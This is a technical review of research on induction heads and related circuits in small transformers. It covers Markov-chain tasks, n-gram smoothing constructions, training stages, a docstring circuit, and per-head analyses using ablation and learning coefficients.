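In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer attention-only model with one head per layer. Each input was a list of items and their labels, followed by one of the items again, and the model had to give that item's label. The model used only 32 tokens and 32 positions, so the researchers could display all the relevant weights. The first head attended to the previous position and copied the item there. The second head matched the current item against these copies to retrieve its label, which the output matrix then read off.

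They then simplified the model so that each head's output had its own slot in the stream, and started training from zero weights. They proved that training could change the weights in only 19 independent ways. In experiments just three of these grew large, one for each step of the circuit, and training only those three gave almost the same loss curve. For this reduced model, they proved the order in which the steps develop:

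1. The output matrix first learns to copy whatever the second head returns. Untrained attention returns an average of the whole list, which includes the right label, so this already helps a little.
2. The second head then learns to match. Untrained first-layer attention also averages, but an item's share is largest at its own label, where the fewest tokens have accumulated.
3. The previous-token head sharpens last, once the other two steps can use its output.

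The total time grows with the square of the number of pairs in the list. The proof assumes that the items are perfectly distinct and that the question is always about the last pair.

Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, trained more standard transformers to find a matching vector among random ones and copy the vector that follows it. The previous-token and induction patterns appeared together as the loss dropped, and the previous-token head was always in the earlier layer. The researchers then froze the attention blocks and retrained only the input and output embeddings on Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters. The model learned the new task quickly, which suggests that the circuit was not specific to random vectors.

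For natural text, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two training settings predict when induction heads appear. If each update uses B texts of C tokens, the number of updates is approximately

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Its predictions correlated with the observed token counts at r = 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference.

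Doubling the length of the texts cuts the number of updates needed by about 35 per cent but raises the number of tokens needed by about 30 per cent. Muşat and colleagues, however, found that longer lists only slow learning down. The difference probably comes from the tasks. A longer list makes the right label harder to find and still gives the model only one prediction to learn from, whereas a longer natural text also adds predictions per update and repeated phrases.

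For induction heads to form, repetition in the training text has to help predict the next token. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text, varying how often tokens recurred and how reliably a recurring token was followed by the same token as before. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. The fitted boundary for forming induction heads was a reliability of about 37 per cent when such recurrences made up 10 per cent of tokens, and about 89 per cent when they made up 1 per cent. When the underlying statistics made each token independent of the one before, no head reached a high score for induction-like attention, even with frequent, reliable repetition, although other measures showed partial induction.

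### A longer chain: argument names in Python

Induction can also be one step in a larger circuit. In *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) studied how a model predicts argument names in a docstring, the description inside a Python function. If the function's definition lists the arguments "load, size, files, last", the docstring usually describes them in that order, with the word "param" before each name. After the lines for "load" and "size", the model predicted "files" about 75 per cent of the time.

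Plain induction fails here. The current token is "param", and the names that followed it earlier were "load" and "size", which the docstring has already used. The circuit instead retrieves "size" and uses it to find "files":

1. In the definition, a second-layer head copies "size" to the comma after it. A third-layer head copies it from the comma to "files", which is V-composition.
2. In the docstring, a first-layer head appears to mark "size" as a token that followed "param". The second-layer head uses this mark to attend from the last "param" to "size" and copy it there, as an ordinary induction head would.
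3. Two fourth-layer heads now have "size" in their query at "param" and in their key at "files". They attend to "files" and copy it, using both Q- and K-composition.

The same second-layer head does the copying in steps 1 and 2. At a comma it attends to the last few tokens, and at "param" it acts as an induction head. A label based on only one of these patterns would describe only part of what the head does.

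Heimersheim and Janiak traced the route by replacing activations with those from prompts with different names. To exclude simpler strategies, such as counting lines, they added extra arguments to the definition, which lowered the model's accuracy to 56 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for chance. When they kept only eight heads and replaced the outputs of all the others, accuracy was 42 per cent. They say the circuit recovers up to half of the model's performance, but it recovers closer to two-thirds of the model's accuracy above chance. Adding three more heads brought accuracy to 58 per cent, while removing two heads from the full model raised it to 72 per cent, so some heads outside the circuit evidently help and others interfere. The eight-head test kept every connection between those heads, so it doesn't confirm the exact route.

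The paper describes the circuit as having three levels of composition. Its authors chose the task because a similar three-layer model couldn't do it, even though no route in the circuit passes through more than three heads. Neel Nanda, who trained both models, suggested that the three-layer model may have lacked data or capacity. Three-layer models with MLPs later performed the task.

### When composition is optional

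A task that seems to need two steps may not need two layers. Adhikari's one-layer model with two heads, described earlier, always picked out the name that appeared only once. GPT-2 small uses many heads across several layers for the same task in full sentences. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complex than a single task requires because those models learn many tasks at once. The small model's task was much easier, though, because the names always came in the same three positions. Without position information, its accuracy fell to about 70 per cent.

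Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, which did use composition. To find out which kind, he subtracted the first layer's output from only the query, key or value input of the second head.

| Input without the first layer's output | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Query | about 100% |
| Value | about 93% |
| Key | about 27% |

Adhikari's abstract attributes the result mainly to "query-key interactions", but these numbers are evidence that the query and the value matter most. An accuracy near zero is worse than guessing between the two names, so removing the query input must have pushed the model towards the wrong name. The size of the drop therefore overstates how much information that input carried. Adhikari takes the result as a hint that composition is easier to learn than two independent heads in separate parts of the stream. But the one-layer model with two heads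 also learned the task perfectly, so the comparison doesn't show this.

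## Two-layer models trained on Markov chains: estimating n-grams from the text at hand

An induction head often finds several earlier occurrences of the current token, followed by different tokens. If "Marla" has been followed by "Quent" seven times and by "said" three times, a good model should give "Quent" a probability of about 0.7 after the next "Marla". *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) introduces a training task for studying how small transformers learn to estimate these probabilities.

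In their task, each training sequence comes from a new random Markov chain of order k, which draws every token with probabilities that depend only on the k tokens before it. Order 1 corresponds to bigrams and order 2 to trigrams. Because the probabilities change with every sequence, the model can't store them in its weights and has to estimate them from the text so far. In the standard version, researchers can calculate the best possible prediction and measure how far a model falls short of it.

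### Counting with smoothing

Let u be the last k tokens, N_u(m) the number of times token m has followed u in the text, and N_u the number of times any token has. Plain counting gives m the probability N_u(m)/N_u. If u has occurred once before and was followed by B, then B gets a probability of 1 and every other token gets 0, so the loss is infinite if a different token follows u this time.

The best prediction depends on how the researchers draw the chains. They usually draw the probabilities for each context independently from a Dirichlet distribution, which has a parameter α. At α = 1, every possible set of probabilities is equally likely. The best prediction is then

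p(m) = (N_u(m) + α) / (N_u + α|V|)

where |V| is the number of different tokens. This is add-α smoothing, and it amounts to pretending that each token had already followed u α times before the text began. With two tokens and α = 1, a single observation of B gives B a probability of 2/3, and ten out of ten give 11/12.

Smoothing matters more as k grows, because exact repeats of a context become rare. A vocabulary of five tokens gives 25 possible contexts of length 2 and 625 of length 4.

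### Copying heads and a matching head

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, constructed a two-layer attention-only transformer that produces smoothed estimates for chains of any order k. It extends the induction circuit from one token of context to k:

1. The first layer has k copying heads. Head 1 copies the token one position back, head 2 the token two positions back, and so on. Each writes to its own part of the residual stream.
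2. The second layer has one matching head. It compares the last k tokens of the text with the k tokens before each earlier position, place by place. A match in the most recent place adds β_1 to the attention score, a match in the next place adds β_2, and so on.
3. The head copies the token at each position in proportion to its attention weight.

Softmax exponentiates the scores, so each additional match multiplies a position's weight. If every β has the same value, a position with r matches has a weight proportional to e^(βr), and the prediction is

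p(m) = (total weight of positions that hold m) / (total weight of all positions)

For example, if k = 2 and the text is "A B B A A A A B", the current context is "A B", and six earlier positions have two tokens before them.

| Earlier context | Next token | Matches | Weight at β = 5 | Weight at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B | B | both | 22,026 | 7.39 |
| B B | A | recent token | 148 | 2.72 |
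| B A | A | none | 1 | 1 |
| A A | A | older token | 148 | 2.72 |
| A A | A | older token | 148 | 2.72 |
| A A | B | older token | 148 | 2.72 |

At β = 5 the single exact match dominates, and B gets a probability of 0.98, close to the result of plain counting. At β = 1 the partial matches reduce this to 0.52. At β = 0 all six positions count equally and B gets 1/3, its share of the six tokens.

D'Angelo and colleagues rewrite the estimate as a mixture of n-gram models. With γ = e^β − 1, an exact match has weight (1 + γ)² = 1 + 2γ + γ². The position adds 1 to the single-token count, γ to the count for a match in each of the two places, and γ² to the count for a match in both. In the example, at β = 1, single-token frequencies make up 31 per cent of the prediction, one-place matches 54 per cent and exact matches 15 per cent.

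Statisticians used similar mixtures long before transformers. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing combines n-gram estimates of different lengths in fixed proportions, and Katz back-off uses the longest context that has occurred before. In the transformer, the proportions depend on the text. If the full context has never occurred, the exact-match term is zero and the prediction comes from the shorter matches, as in back-off. The transformer also counts matches on the older token alone, which are in-context skip n-grams, while the two classical methods use only unbroken runs of recent tokens.

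The construction uses the matching head's output directly as probabilities. A standard transformer applies another softmax at the end, so its logits would have to be the logarithms of these probabilities to reproduce them exactly. Without an MLP, the model can only scale the head's output. With two tokens, scaling works well when the probabilities are near ½, because the log-odds of p are then about 4(p − ½). With this approximation, the final softmax turns 0.80 into 0.77, but 0.98 into 0.87.

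### The start token as imaginary counts

Many language models place a special token at the start of every text. In the construction, the matching head gives this token a fixed score κ, and the token's value is an equal mixture of all the ordinary tokens. The special token therefore adds e^κ/|V| to each ordinary token's total. Setting κ = kβ + ln(α|V|) makes this amount equal to the weight of α exact matches, so for large β the result is add-α smoothing.

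In the example with β = 5 and α = 1, the start token has a weight of 44,053, split equally between A and B. The probability of B falls from 0.98 to 0.66, almost exactly the 2/3 that add-1 smoothing gives.

Without a start token, a β of about 1.7 would also give B a probability of 2/3 here, but the right value varies with the text. D'Angelo and colleagues derived an approximate formula for it. For order-2 chains with five tokens and α = 1, the formula gives a β of about 2.0 after 64 tokens and 4.4 after 1,024. β rises because partial matches should count for less as exact matches accumulate.

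### How closely trained models follow the construction

D'Angelo and colleagues tested the construction on order-2 chains with five tokens, comparing it with a trained attention-only model and with a standard two-layer transformer that included MLPs. When the contexts were unrelated, the trained models came close to the best possible predictor with or without a start token. Their matching heads attended to exact matches and the start token when there was one, and to both exact and partial matches when there wasn't.

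In a second version of the task, contexts with the same recent token had similar continuations, so partial matches were informative. The trained models then used partial matches even with a start token, and they clearly outperformed add-α smoothing at every fixed α tested. Training only β_1 and β_2 in the construction worked equally well. Training made β_1 larger, so a match on the recent token counted for more than a match on the older one, as the task's design would suggest.

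The first-layer heads copied from one and two positions back, and the second-layer weights had the predicted form. However, in the model without a start token, the researchers had initialised the first layer to copy this way, so that run shows only that training kept the copying heads. They relied on weights, attention patterns and predictions rather than ablation. Their classical baselines were plain counting and add-α smoothing, so we don't know whether the trained models would beat well-tuned Jelinek–Mercer smoothing.

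Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, compared transformers with the best possible predictor on chains with more structure. In one task, each of 64 tokens stood for a pair of symbols, and each half of the pair followed its own chain. Two-layer models came close to the best predictor. The researchers then shuffled the token labels without retraining, so the pairs no longer fit the pattern. A predictor that still assumed the old pairs lost 2.299 bits per token more than one that knew the true probabilities. The transformer lost 2.309 bits more, so it made nearly the same mistake.

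Two-layer models did much worse when the assignment of tokens to pairs changed with every sequence and they had to infer it. After 1,024 tokens, their loss was 0.134 to 0.143 bits higher than that of a predictor that knew the chain. Measured against the same baseline, the excess loss was 0.124 bits for a predictor that ignored the pairs and 0.038 bits for the best predictor that wasn't given the chain. Eight-layer models reached 0.040 bits, but they also had more training, so depth alone may not explain the improvement.

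### How many layers and heads order k requires

The construction with k copying heads becomes wide for large k, but an attention-only model can use depth instead. If one head copies the previous token, each position holds two tokens. A head in the next layer can copy the pair from two positions back, so that each position holds four tokens, and a head in a third layer can bring this to eight. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transformers on Markov Data* that attention-only models need only on the order of log k layers.

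They also proved a lower bound, under an assumption about the attention patterns. If layer ℓ has H_ℓ heads, the last of L layers can't match k tokens of context when

(H_1 + 1)(H_2 + 1) … (H_{L−1} + 1) ≤ k − 2

For k = 10, a two-layer model therefore needs at least 8 heads in its first layer, and a model with one head per layer needs at least 5 layers.

Ekbote, Makkuva and colleagues proved in *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) that, with MLPs, two layers with one head each are enough for any k.

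| Construction | Layers | Heads in each layer | MLPs and layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Angelo and colleagues | 2 | k, then 1 | no |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | 3 | 1 | yes |
| Ekbote and colleagues, first version | 2 | 2, then 1 | yes |
| Ekbote and colleagues, final version | 2 | 1 | yes |

All four use relative positions, so a head can attend to the token a fixed number of positions back. The last three pack the whole context into a single weighted sum. For k = 2, a first-layer head gives the previous token a weight of 3 and the one before it 9. The context "A B" becomes 9A + 3B and "B A" becomes 3A + 9B, so the sum preserves the order.

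The matching head also needs a sum for the current context, which includes the current token. The three-layer model computes this sum with a head in another layer, and the first two-layer version with a second head in the first layer. In the final version, the MLP computes it from the existing sum. If the text ends "A B A", the existing sum at the last token is 9A + 3B. The MLP can identify the oldest token because that token always has more than two-thirds of the total weight. It subtracts 9A and adds the current token, A, with a weight of 1, leaving 3B + A. This points in the same direction as 9B + 3A, the sum stored after an earlier "B A". Layer normalisation rescales both vectors to the same length, so the matching head compares their directions.

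The circuit needs about one more bit of numerical precision for each extra token of context. It is also poorly suited to smoothing. For the current context "A B", the similarity is 1 for an earlier "A B", 0.95 for "A A", 0.60 for "B A" and 0.32 for "B B". "B A" matches in neither position but scores higher than "B B", which matches the most recent token. The model has to multiply the similarities by a large number so that exact matches dominate, and it then computes nearly unsmoothed counts.

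Ekbote and colleagues also trained a two-layer, single-head model on order-3 chains. The first-layer head attended to the last three tokens, with the most weight on the oldest, as in the construction. Their proof that gradient descent finds an induction head covers only a simplified model trained on order-1 chains.

None of these constructions could close brackets in general, because an opening bracket can be more than k tokens back for any fixed k.

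### Choosing how far back to look

In some texts the relevant token may be one step back, and in others two or three. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, studied sequences in which each token depended on a single earlier token at a fixed distance, called the lag. The lag varied between sequences but the transition probabilities did not, so the model could store the probabilities in its weights but had to infer the lag from the text. They constructed a three-layer attention-only model for this:

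1. At each token, a first-layer head attends to the candidate lags in proportion to how well the token at each one predicts the current token. If the stored probabilities are 0.1 for lag 1 and 0.9 for lag 2, these are also the attention weights.
2. The second layer has one head for each lag, which averages these weights over the text.
3. A selective induction head in the third layer attends to the token at the lag with the highest average. The output matrix then applies the stored transition probabilities to that token.

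The construction performed as well as trained three-layer models and had similar attention patterns. Two-layer attention-only models failed. A model could instead treat the sequences as ordinary n-grams long enough to cover the largest lag, but it would have to estimate far more probabilities from each text. With five tokens and lags up to three, there are 625 combinations of four tokens.

### Stages of training

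Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only models on order-1 chains with two or three tokens. The models first gave every token the same probability. They soon learned to predict from each token's frequency in the text, and kept doing so for a long time. Their loss then dropped quickly as they switched to bigram statistics and approached the best possible predictor. By the end, their attention patterns matched those of an induction circuit. One-layer models never made this switch, even with ten times as much training. On order-2 chains, models with three heads per layer went through single-token, bigram and trigram stages.

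The single-token stage appears to delay the later ones. Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains in which every token was equally common in the long run, so single-token frequencies were useless. These models learned bigrams much faster and did better even when tested on the original kind of chain. Edelman and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified model, the second layer learns to match first, which then leads the first layer to attend to the previous token. Muşat and colleagues found the same order in the task described earlier.

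In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) explained why the switch is so abrupt. They reduced the model to a few parameters, two of which mattered most. One controls attention to the previous token in the first layer, and the other controls matching in the second. Neither helps much without the other, so the model learns slowly while both are small.

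They do help slightly on their own, however. In a random chain, the next token is slightly more likely than usual to repeat the one before the current token, so attending to the previous token improves predictions a little. A similar weak correlation makes matching slightly useful. When the researchers replaced the second-to-last token with a random one, they removed the first advantage, and attention to the previous token started to grow more slowly, as their theory predicted.

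### Memorising chains or estimating them

If training uses a fixed set of chains, a model can instead memorise them all and identify which one produced the current text. Gibson and colleagues varied the number of chains and trained two-layer transformers with MLPs on sequences of ten different tokens.

| Number of training chains | What the model learned after single-token frequencies |
|---|---|
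| below about 94 | it memorised the chains |
| about 94 to 7,000 | it estimated bigrams from the text, then memorised the chains |
| above about 7,000 | it continued to estimate bigrams from the text |

The upper boundary is an extrapolation, because memorisation takes longer and longer as the number of chains approaches it.

The researchers ablated one connection at a time to find the circuits. The model that estimated bigrams used an induction circuit. In the memorising model, the first layer also attended to the previous token, but the second layer averaged information about token pairs over the whole text. An MLP used this average and the current token to retrieve the memorised probabilities. When the researchers replaced the average from one chain with the average from another, the model predicted according to the second chain.

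Both models had a previous-token head, so finding one is not enough to identify an induction circuit. The induction circuit passed most of its signals through the first MLP, although an attention-only model can do the same task.

At the lower boundary, which circuit dominates depends on how fast each one forms. The circuit that predicts better early in training gains influence on the output, which weakens the learning signal for the other. Slowing the growth of attention to the previous token roughly doubled the number of chains needed for the induction circuit to dominate. Giving the model the chain's identity sped up memorisation and raised the number needed tenfold.

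### Overlap weighting in a 7-billion-parameter model

In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) looked for overlap weighting in Mistral-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads. He gave it 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels and measured each head's attention to tokens that followed an earlier occurrence of the latest text. He compared this with the head's average attention at the same distance, leaving out the start token and other tokens that attract attention regardless of context.

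| Length of the repeat | Attention relative to average |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 1.71 |
| 2 tokens | 3.80 |
| 3 or more tokens | 4.6 |

Of the 107 heads that gave at least three times the average attention after a one-token repeat, 101 attended at least 1.5 times as strongly after longer repeats. Oskin describes this as the same exponential weighting that D'Angelo and colleagues found. The averages support a preference for longer repeats but not a constant factor per token, since the second token multiplies attention by 2.2 and the third by only 1.2. Oskin counted only unbroken repeats, so he didn't test whether the heads use matches with gaps.

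Some heads used more than repeated runs of tokens. Oskin selected 16 heads that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, and compared their choice of occurrence with that of a rule that picks the longest repeat. In about a tenth of the cases where the heads triggered a copy, the token after their chosen occurrence was the one the model predicted, and the token after the rule's choice was not. In nearly 80 per cent of these cases, the token before the heads' choice didn't match the token before the current word. After "to pay the", for example, the heads chose the occurrence in "to tell the coach" from the scene just before. Oskin did not ablate any heads, so his results show where the model attends but not how much its predictions depend on that attention.

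## A two-layer model of natural text: which heads hold which multigrams

Researchers know exactly which statistics a model has to learn to predict a Markov chain, but ordinary text mixes thousands of patterns, and nobody has a formula for the best prediction. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small attention-only transformer on ordinary text and tracked what it learned over time. Wang and colleagues then removed the same model's heads one at a time to see which predictions depended on each one.

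### The model and its training stages

The model has two layers of eight heads, a residual stream of width 256 and a context of 1,024 tokens. Of its 3,355,016 parameters, about 2.56 million are in the embedding and unembedding tables for its 5,000 tokens. Each head has about 33,000 parameters. Position information goes into the queries and keys but not the values, so it can affect where a head attends, but the head doesn't copy it.

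Training took 50,000 steps of 100 texts each, or about 5 billion tokens. The texts came from a filtered version of the Pile, a large public collection that includes web pages, scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code.

| Stage | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | the model learns bigrams |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | it learns common n-grams and skip n-grams |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | previous-token heads develop |
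| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | induction heads develop |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | the model converges |

The model's predictions were closest to the bigram frequencies of the training text at the end of LM1, when their cross-entropy was only 0.3 above the lowest possible value. Setting the position information to zero made almost no difference to the predictions until then, but made them worse from LM2 on.

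To test longer n-grams, Hoogland and colleagues used entries in GPT-2's vocabulary that their own smaller tokenizer splits into several tokens. They compared the loss on each entry's last token with the average loss at the same position in ordinary text. For three- and four-token entries, the loss fell sharply relative to that average during LM2. Many of this model's n-grams are spellings of single words. For example, the tokenizer splits "Linux" into "L", "in" and "ux", and the model got better at predicting the later parts.

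Like the two-layer model, a one-layer model trained on the same text matched bigram statistics most closely at step 900 and then began to improve on common n-grams. The second layer made a clear difference only later, when the induction circuit developed. The heads that form this circuit had already begun to compose during LM2, before their attention patterns changed much.

The induction heads developed between steps 8,500 and 17,000, whereas the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted predicts them after about 1,400 steps for this batch size and text length. The formula came from models with at least 50 million parameters, so it may not extend to a model this small.

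### How the heads got their labels

Wang and colleagues number the layers and heads from zero, so 0:7 is the last head in the first layer and 1:0 is the first head in the second. They used the following procedure to find out what each head does:

1. They replaced the head's output with its average and measured how much the loss rose at each token in 100,000 training samples.
2. They kept the 1,000 tokens where it rose most.
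3. A program checked each of these tokens against four patterns in a fixed order and assigned the first one that fitted.
4. The pattern that accounted for the most tokens became the head's label. The researchers also inspected the tokens by hand.

| Order | Pattern | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | induction | the next token completes a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, and the head attends most to the token that an induction or previous-token head would |
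| 2 | bracket-like | the next token closes an earlier opener, and everything in between is correctly nested |
| 3 | skip n-gram | the tokens match an entry on a prepared list, such as "prevent … from" |
| 4 | n-gram | the run from the most-attended token to the next token occurs at least twice among the examples |

The second category includes brackets, quotation marks and "neither … nor", as well as the asterisks and underscores that mark bold and italic text, and other pairs such as "both … and", "more … than", "most … ever" and "Why … ?". A head with a high bracket-like percentage therefore doesn't necessarily match brackets. Wang and colleagues left out verb phrases such as "prevent … from" because the second part is often optional and depends on the verb, but "ever" is optional too, since "the most expensive car" is complete without it.

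The researchers had already identified the previous-token and induction heads from their attention patterns. They also set aside head 0:5, which attends almost entirely to the current token. They call the remaining heads multigram heads.

| Head | Main role | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0:0 | n-grams | "Chamber of Commerce", "plenty of room" |
| 0:1 | previous token | especially in proper nouns |
| 0:2 | n-grams | also words after a closing parenthesis |
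| 0:3 | n-grams | various |
| 0:4 | previous token | especially in dates and runs of spaces |
| 0:5 | current token | role not fully understood |
| 0:6 | n-grams | also words after a closing quotation mark |
| 0:7 | bracket-like (23.4%) | brackets, double spaces, starts of sentences |
| 1:0 | n-grams | prices, "first-ever", "years ago" |
| 1:1 | n-grams, with 37.5% skip n-grams | proper nouns, "more … than" |
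| 1:2 | n-grams | dates, starts of sentences |
| 1:3 | bracket-like (43.2%) | "neither … nor", "Why … ?" |
| 1:4 | skip n-grams (43.6%) | "prevent … from", "keep … safe" |
| 1:5 | bracket-like (98%) | round, square and curly brackets, quotation marks |
| 1:6 | induction | especially in code |
| 1:7 | induction | repeated sequences in general |

Head 1:5 is the most clearly specialized. Nearly all of the tokens it affects most are closing brackets or quotation marks, and it mostly attends to the matching opener. Head 0:7 affects similar tokens but spreads its attention more widely, and it appears to help 1:5 with nested brackets.

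The percentages for the other heads depend more on how the program sorted the tokens. Bracket-like patterns are a special case of skip n-grams, and the program checks for them first. Without the bracket category, 1:3 could count as a skip n-gram head, with up to 75.8 per cent of its tokens classed as skip n-grams instead of 32.6 per cent. Its bracket-like tokens are mostly paired expressions, so its bracket label is weak evidence that it can match a "(" with a ")".

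The labels are also relative, since head 0:7 counts as bracket-like although the program put fewer than a quarter of its tokens in that category. That figure may be too low, because the program sometimes failed to recognise quotation marks. Some of the head's other tokens came after capitalised text set off by several spaces, which works somewhat like a bracketed phrase. Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about head 1:4, giving skip n-grams as its main role in one place but elsewhere listing it among the heads that deal almost entirely with n-grams.

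The n-gram test is lenient because it has no minimum attention weight and no comparison with chance. Any pair of tokens that occurs twice among a head's 1,000 examples can pass if the head attends most to the first token. Common pairs such as "of the" would often pass. By the end of training, the four patterns accounted for almost all the tokens of every head, in some cases only after manual inspection. This is weak evidence that the n-gram heads store specific phrases.

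The procedure also examines only extreme cases. If every sample fills the context, 1,000 tokens are about one in every 100,000. These are the tokens where the model depends most on the head, which may do something different on the rest of the text. Ablation can also miss a multigram if the model has a backup head for it.

### A complexity score for each head

Wang and colleagues also wanted a method that doesn't rely on sorting examples, so they adapted the local learning coefficient to measure how much a head has learned. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, and measures how precisely a model's weights have to be specified to keep its loss low.

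Let V(t) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within t of the trained model's. The coefficient is

λ = −lim_{t→0} log₂ [V(t/2) / V(t)]

The learning coefficient λ is the number of extra bits it takes to describe weights whose loss is twice as close to the trained model's. If the loss is w² for a single weight w, the values of w with loss below t run from −√t to √t. Halving t shrinks this range by a factor of √2, or half a bit, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, λ is 1/4, and if the weight has no effect on the loss, λ is 0. A lower λ means the weights can vary in more ways without hurting predictions.

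The refined coefficient applies this to one head, whose trained weights are v*, while all the other weights stay fixed at u*. Researchers can also calculate the loss on a different kind of text, such as code. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ [average of ℓ(u*, v) − ℓ(u*, v*)]

where ℓ is the loss on the chosen text. A sampling program makes many small random changes to the head's weights and takes the average over the settings v that it visits. It aims to visit each one with a probability proportional to

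exp(−nβ ℓ(u*, v) − (γ/2)‖v − v*‖²)

The first term favours settings with a low loss, and the second keeps the program close to the trained weights. For losses of w² and w⁴, the formula gives exactly 1/2 and 1/4 when γ is zero. Wang and colleagues set nβ to 30, so an estimate of 3 means the random changes raised the loss by 0.1 on average.

Multigram heads with higher coefficients tended to hold more distinct multigrams. In the second layer, the induction heads and the bracket head 1:5, which follow simpler rules, had lower coefficients. This fits the idea that a list of phrases takes more information to specify than a rule that works for any phrase. However, the correlation rests on only 11 multigram heads. The counts also come from the same 1,000 examples per head, so they reflect the variety of a head's worst-hit tokens rather than everything it stores. Head 1:5 was bound to have a low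 count because there are few kinds of bracket.

The two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient on ordinary text, but 1:6 had a much higher one on code. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that 1:6 had specialised in patterns common in code. When they ablated each head, the tokens whose predictions worsened most without 1:6 did involve more punctuation and special characters than those for 1:7. Head 1:7 also developed several thousand training steps earlier than 1:6.

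The estimates are uncertain because the theory assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues trust the order of the heads more than the exact values. In support of this, they got a very similar order at the end of training by replacing each head's output with its output on another text and measuring the damage.

The researchers also grouped the heads by how their coefficients changed during training. In the second layer, four clustering methods consistently separated the induction heads from the rest. The separation was less clear in the first layer, where splitting the heads into two groups put head 0:0 with the previous-token and current-token heads instead of the other multigram heads. They chose the number of groups by eye, so the match between groups and head types partly reflects that choice.

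Hoogland and colleagues used the whole model's coefficient to define the training stages, placing a boundary wherever it levelled off. The exact boundaries depend on the settings. In a later analysis of several kinds of text, the fall that marks LM3 often came between steps 5,500 and 8,000, which Wang and colleagues think was probably because nβ changed from 23 to 30.

### Multigrams that move between heads

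Wang and colleagues repeated the ablations on a copy of the model from step 8,500 and found that several heads had changed roles by the end of training. At step 8,500, removing head 0:0 damaged predictions of "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By the end, those predictions depended on head 1:0, which had shown no sign of involvement earlier. Head 0:0 still mattered for "ago" at the end of "Santiago" and "archipelago".

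Head 0:7 changed even more. It first handled words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions", as well as the comparison "more … than". Later it mainly affected brackets, and head 1:1 took over the comparison. The two previous-token heads also began as simple n-gram heads. A head's label therefore applies only to a particular point in training.

These changes were found by comparing lists of 1,000 tokens. A phrase can drop off a head's list because other phrases are now affected more, or because a second head has also learned it. The lists show that the model's dependence shifted from one head to another, but they don't show that the first head lost what it had stored.

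Wang and colleagues found separate evidence with the refined coefficient, which measures how much each head's weights matter for matching a one-layer model's predictions instead of the real next tokens. A one-layer model can predict only simpler multigrams. From LM3 onwards, the coefficient fell for the multigram heads in the first layer. In the second layer it rose at first, then fell much less in LM5. The researchers conclude that the first-layer heads gave up some simple multigrams as they began to support the second layer.

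### Other training runs

Wang and colleagues trained three more models with the same design but different random starting points. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) lists the heads of each type.

| Run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
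| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

Every run produced the same broad types of head, but the number of each type and their positions varied. A head's index therefore doesn't indicate its type in other runs. In each model, all the other heads appeared to be multigram heads. The comparison didn't cover finer categories, so we don't know whether every run produced a bracket specialist like 1:5.

The groups based on the first model's coefficients also fitted the new models fairly well, with some mistakes. In run 2, a previous-token head ended up in the current-token group.

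Hoogland and colleagues trained the model from five starting points and report finding LM1 to LM4 every time, but Wang and colleagues found that some of their runs had no LM3 because the whole model's coefficient never fell. Even in those runs, the coefficients of the multigram heads began to fall after LM2.

### How heads respond to individual tokens

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, studied the same model with a new measure called susceptibility. As with the refined coefficient, they made small random changes to one head's weights. But they also recorded how the loss changed at individual tokens, and compared this with the change in the overall loss L:

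χ = −Cov[rise in L, loss at the token − L]

Suppose two random changes to a head raise the overall loss by 0.1 and 0.3, and the loss at a particular ")" by 0.2 and 0.8. The loss at ")" then rises by 0.1 and 0.5 more than the overall loss. The covariance between this extra rise and the rise in overall loss is 0.02, so χ is −0.02. Damaging this head especially hurts the prediction of that ")", which suggests the head promotes it. If the loss at ")" fell whenever the overall loss rose, χ would be positive, which would suggest the head works against that prediction.

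Baker and colleagues calculated this value for every head on 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text, including code, patents and court opinions. They then used principal component analysis to find the main ways the responses vary together.

| Component | Share of variance, first layer | Share of variance, second layer | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | kinds of token, with similar responses from all heads |
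| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | the induction circuit from the other heads |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | heads linked to closing brackets, less clearly |

The first component mainly separates the starts of words and spaces from the ends of words, and barely distinguishes between heads. In all four training runs, the second component picks out the two previous-token heads and 0:5 in the first layer, and the two induction heads in the second. This confirms the division between the induction circuit and the multigram heads, although that division accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in either layer. Of the variation left after the first component, it accounts for about 39 per cent in the first layer and 45 per cent in the second.

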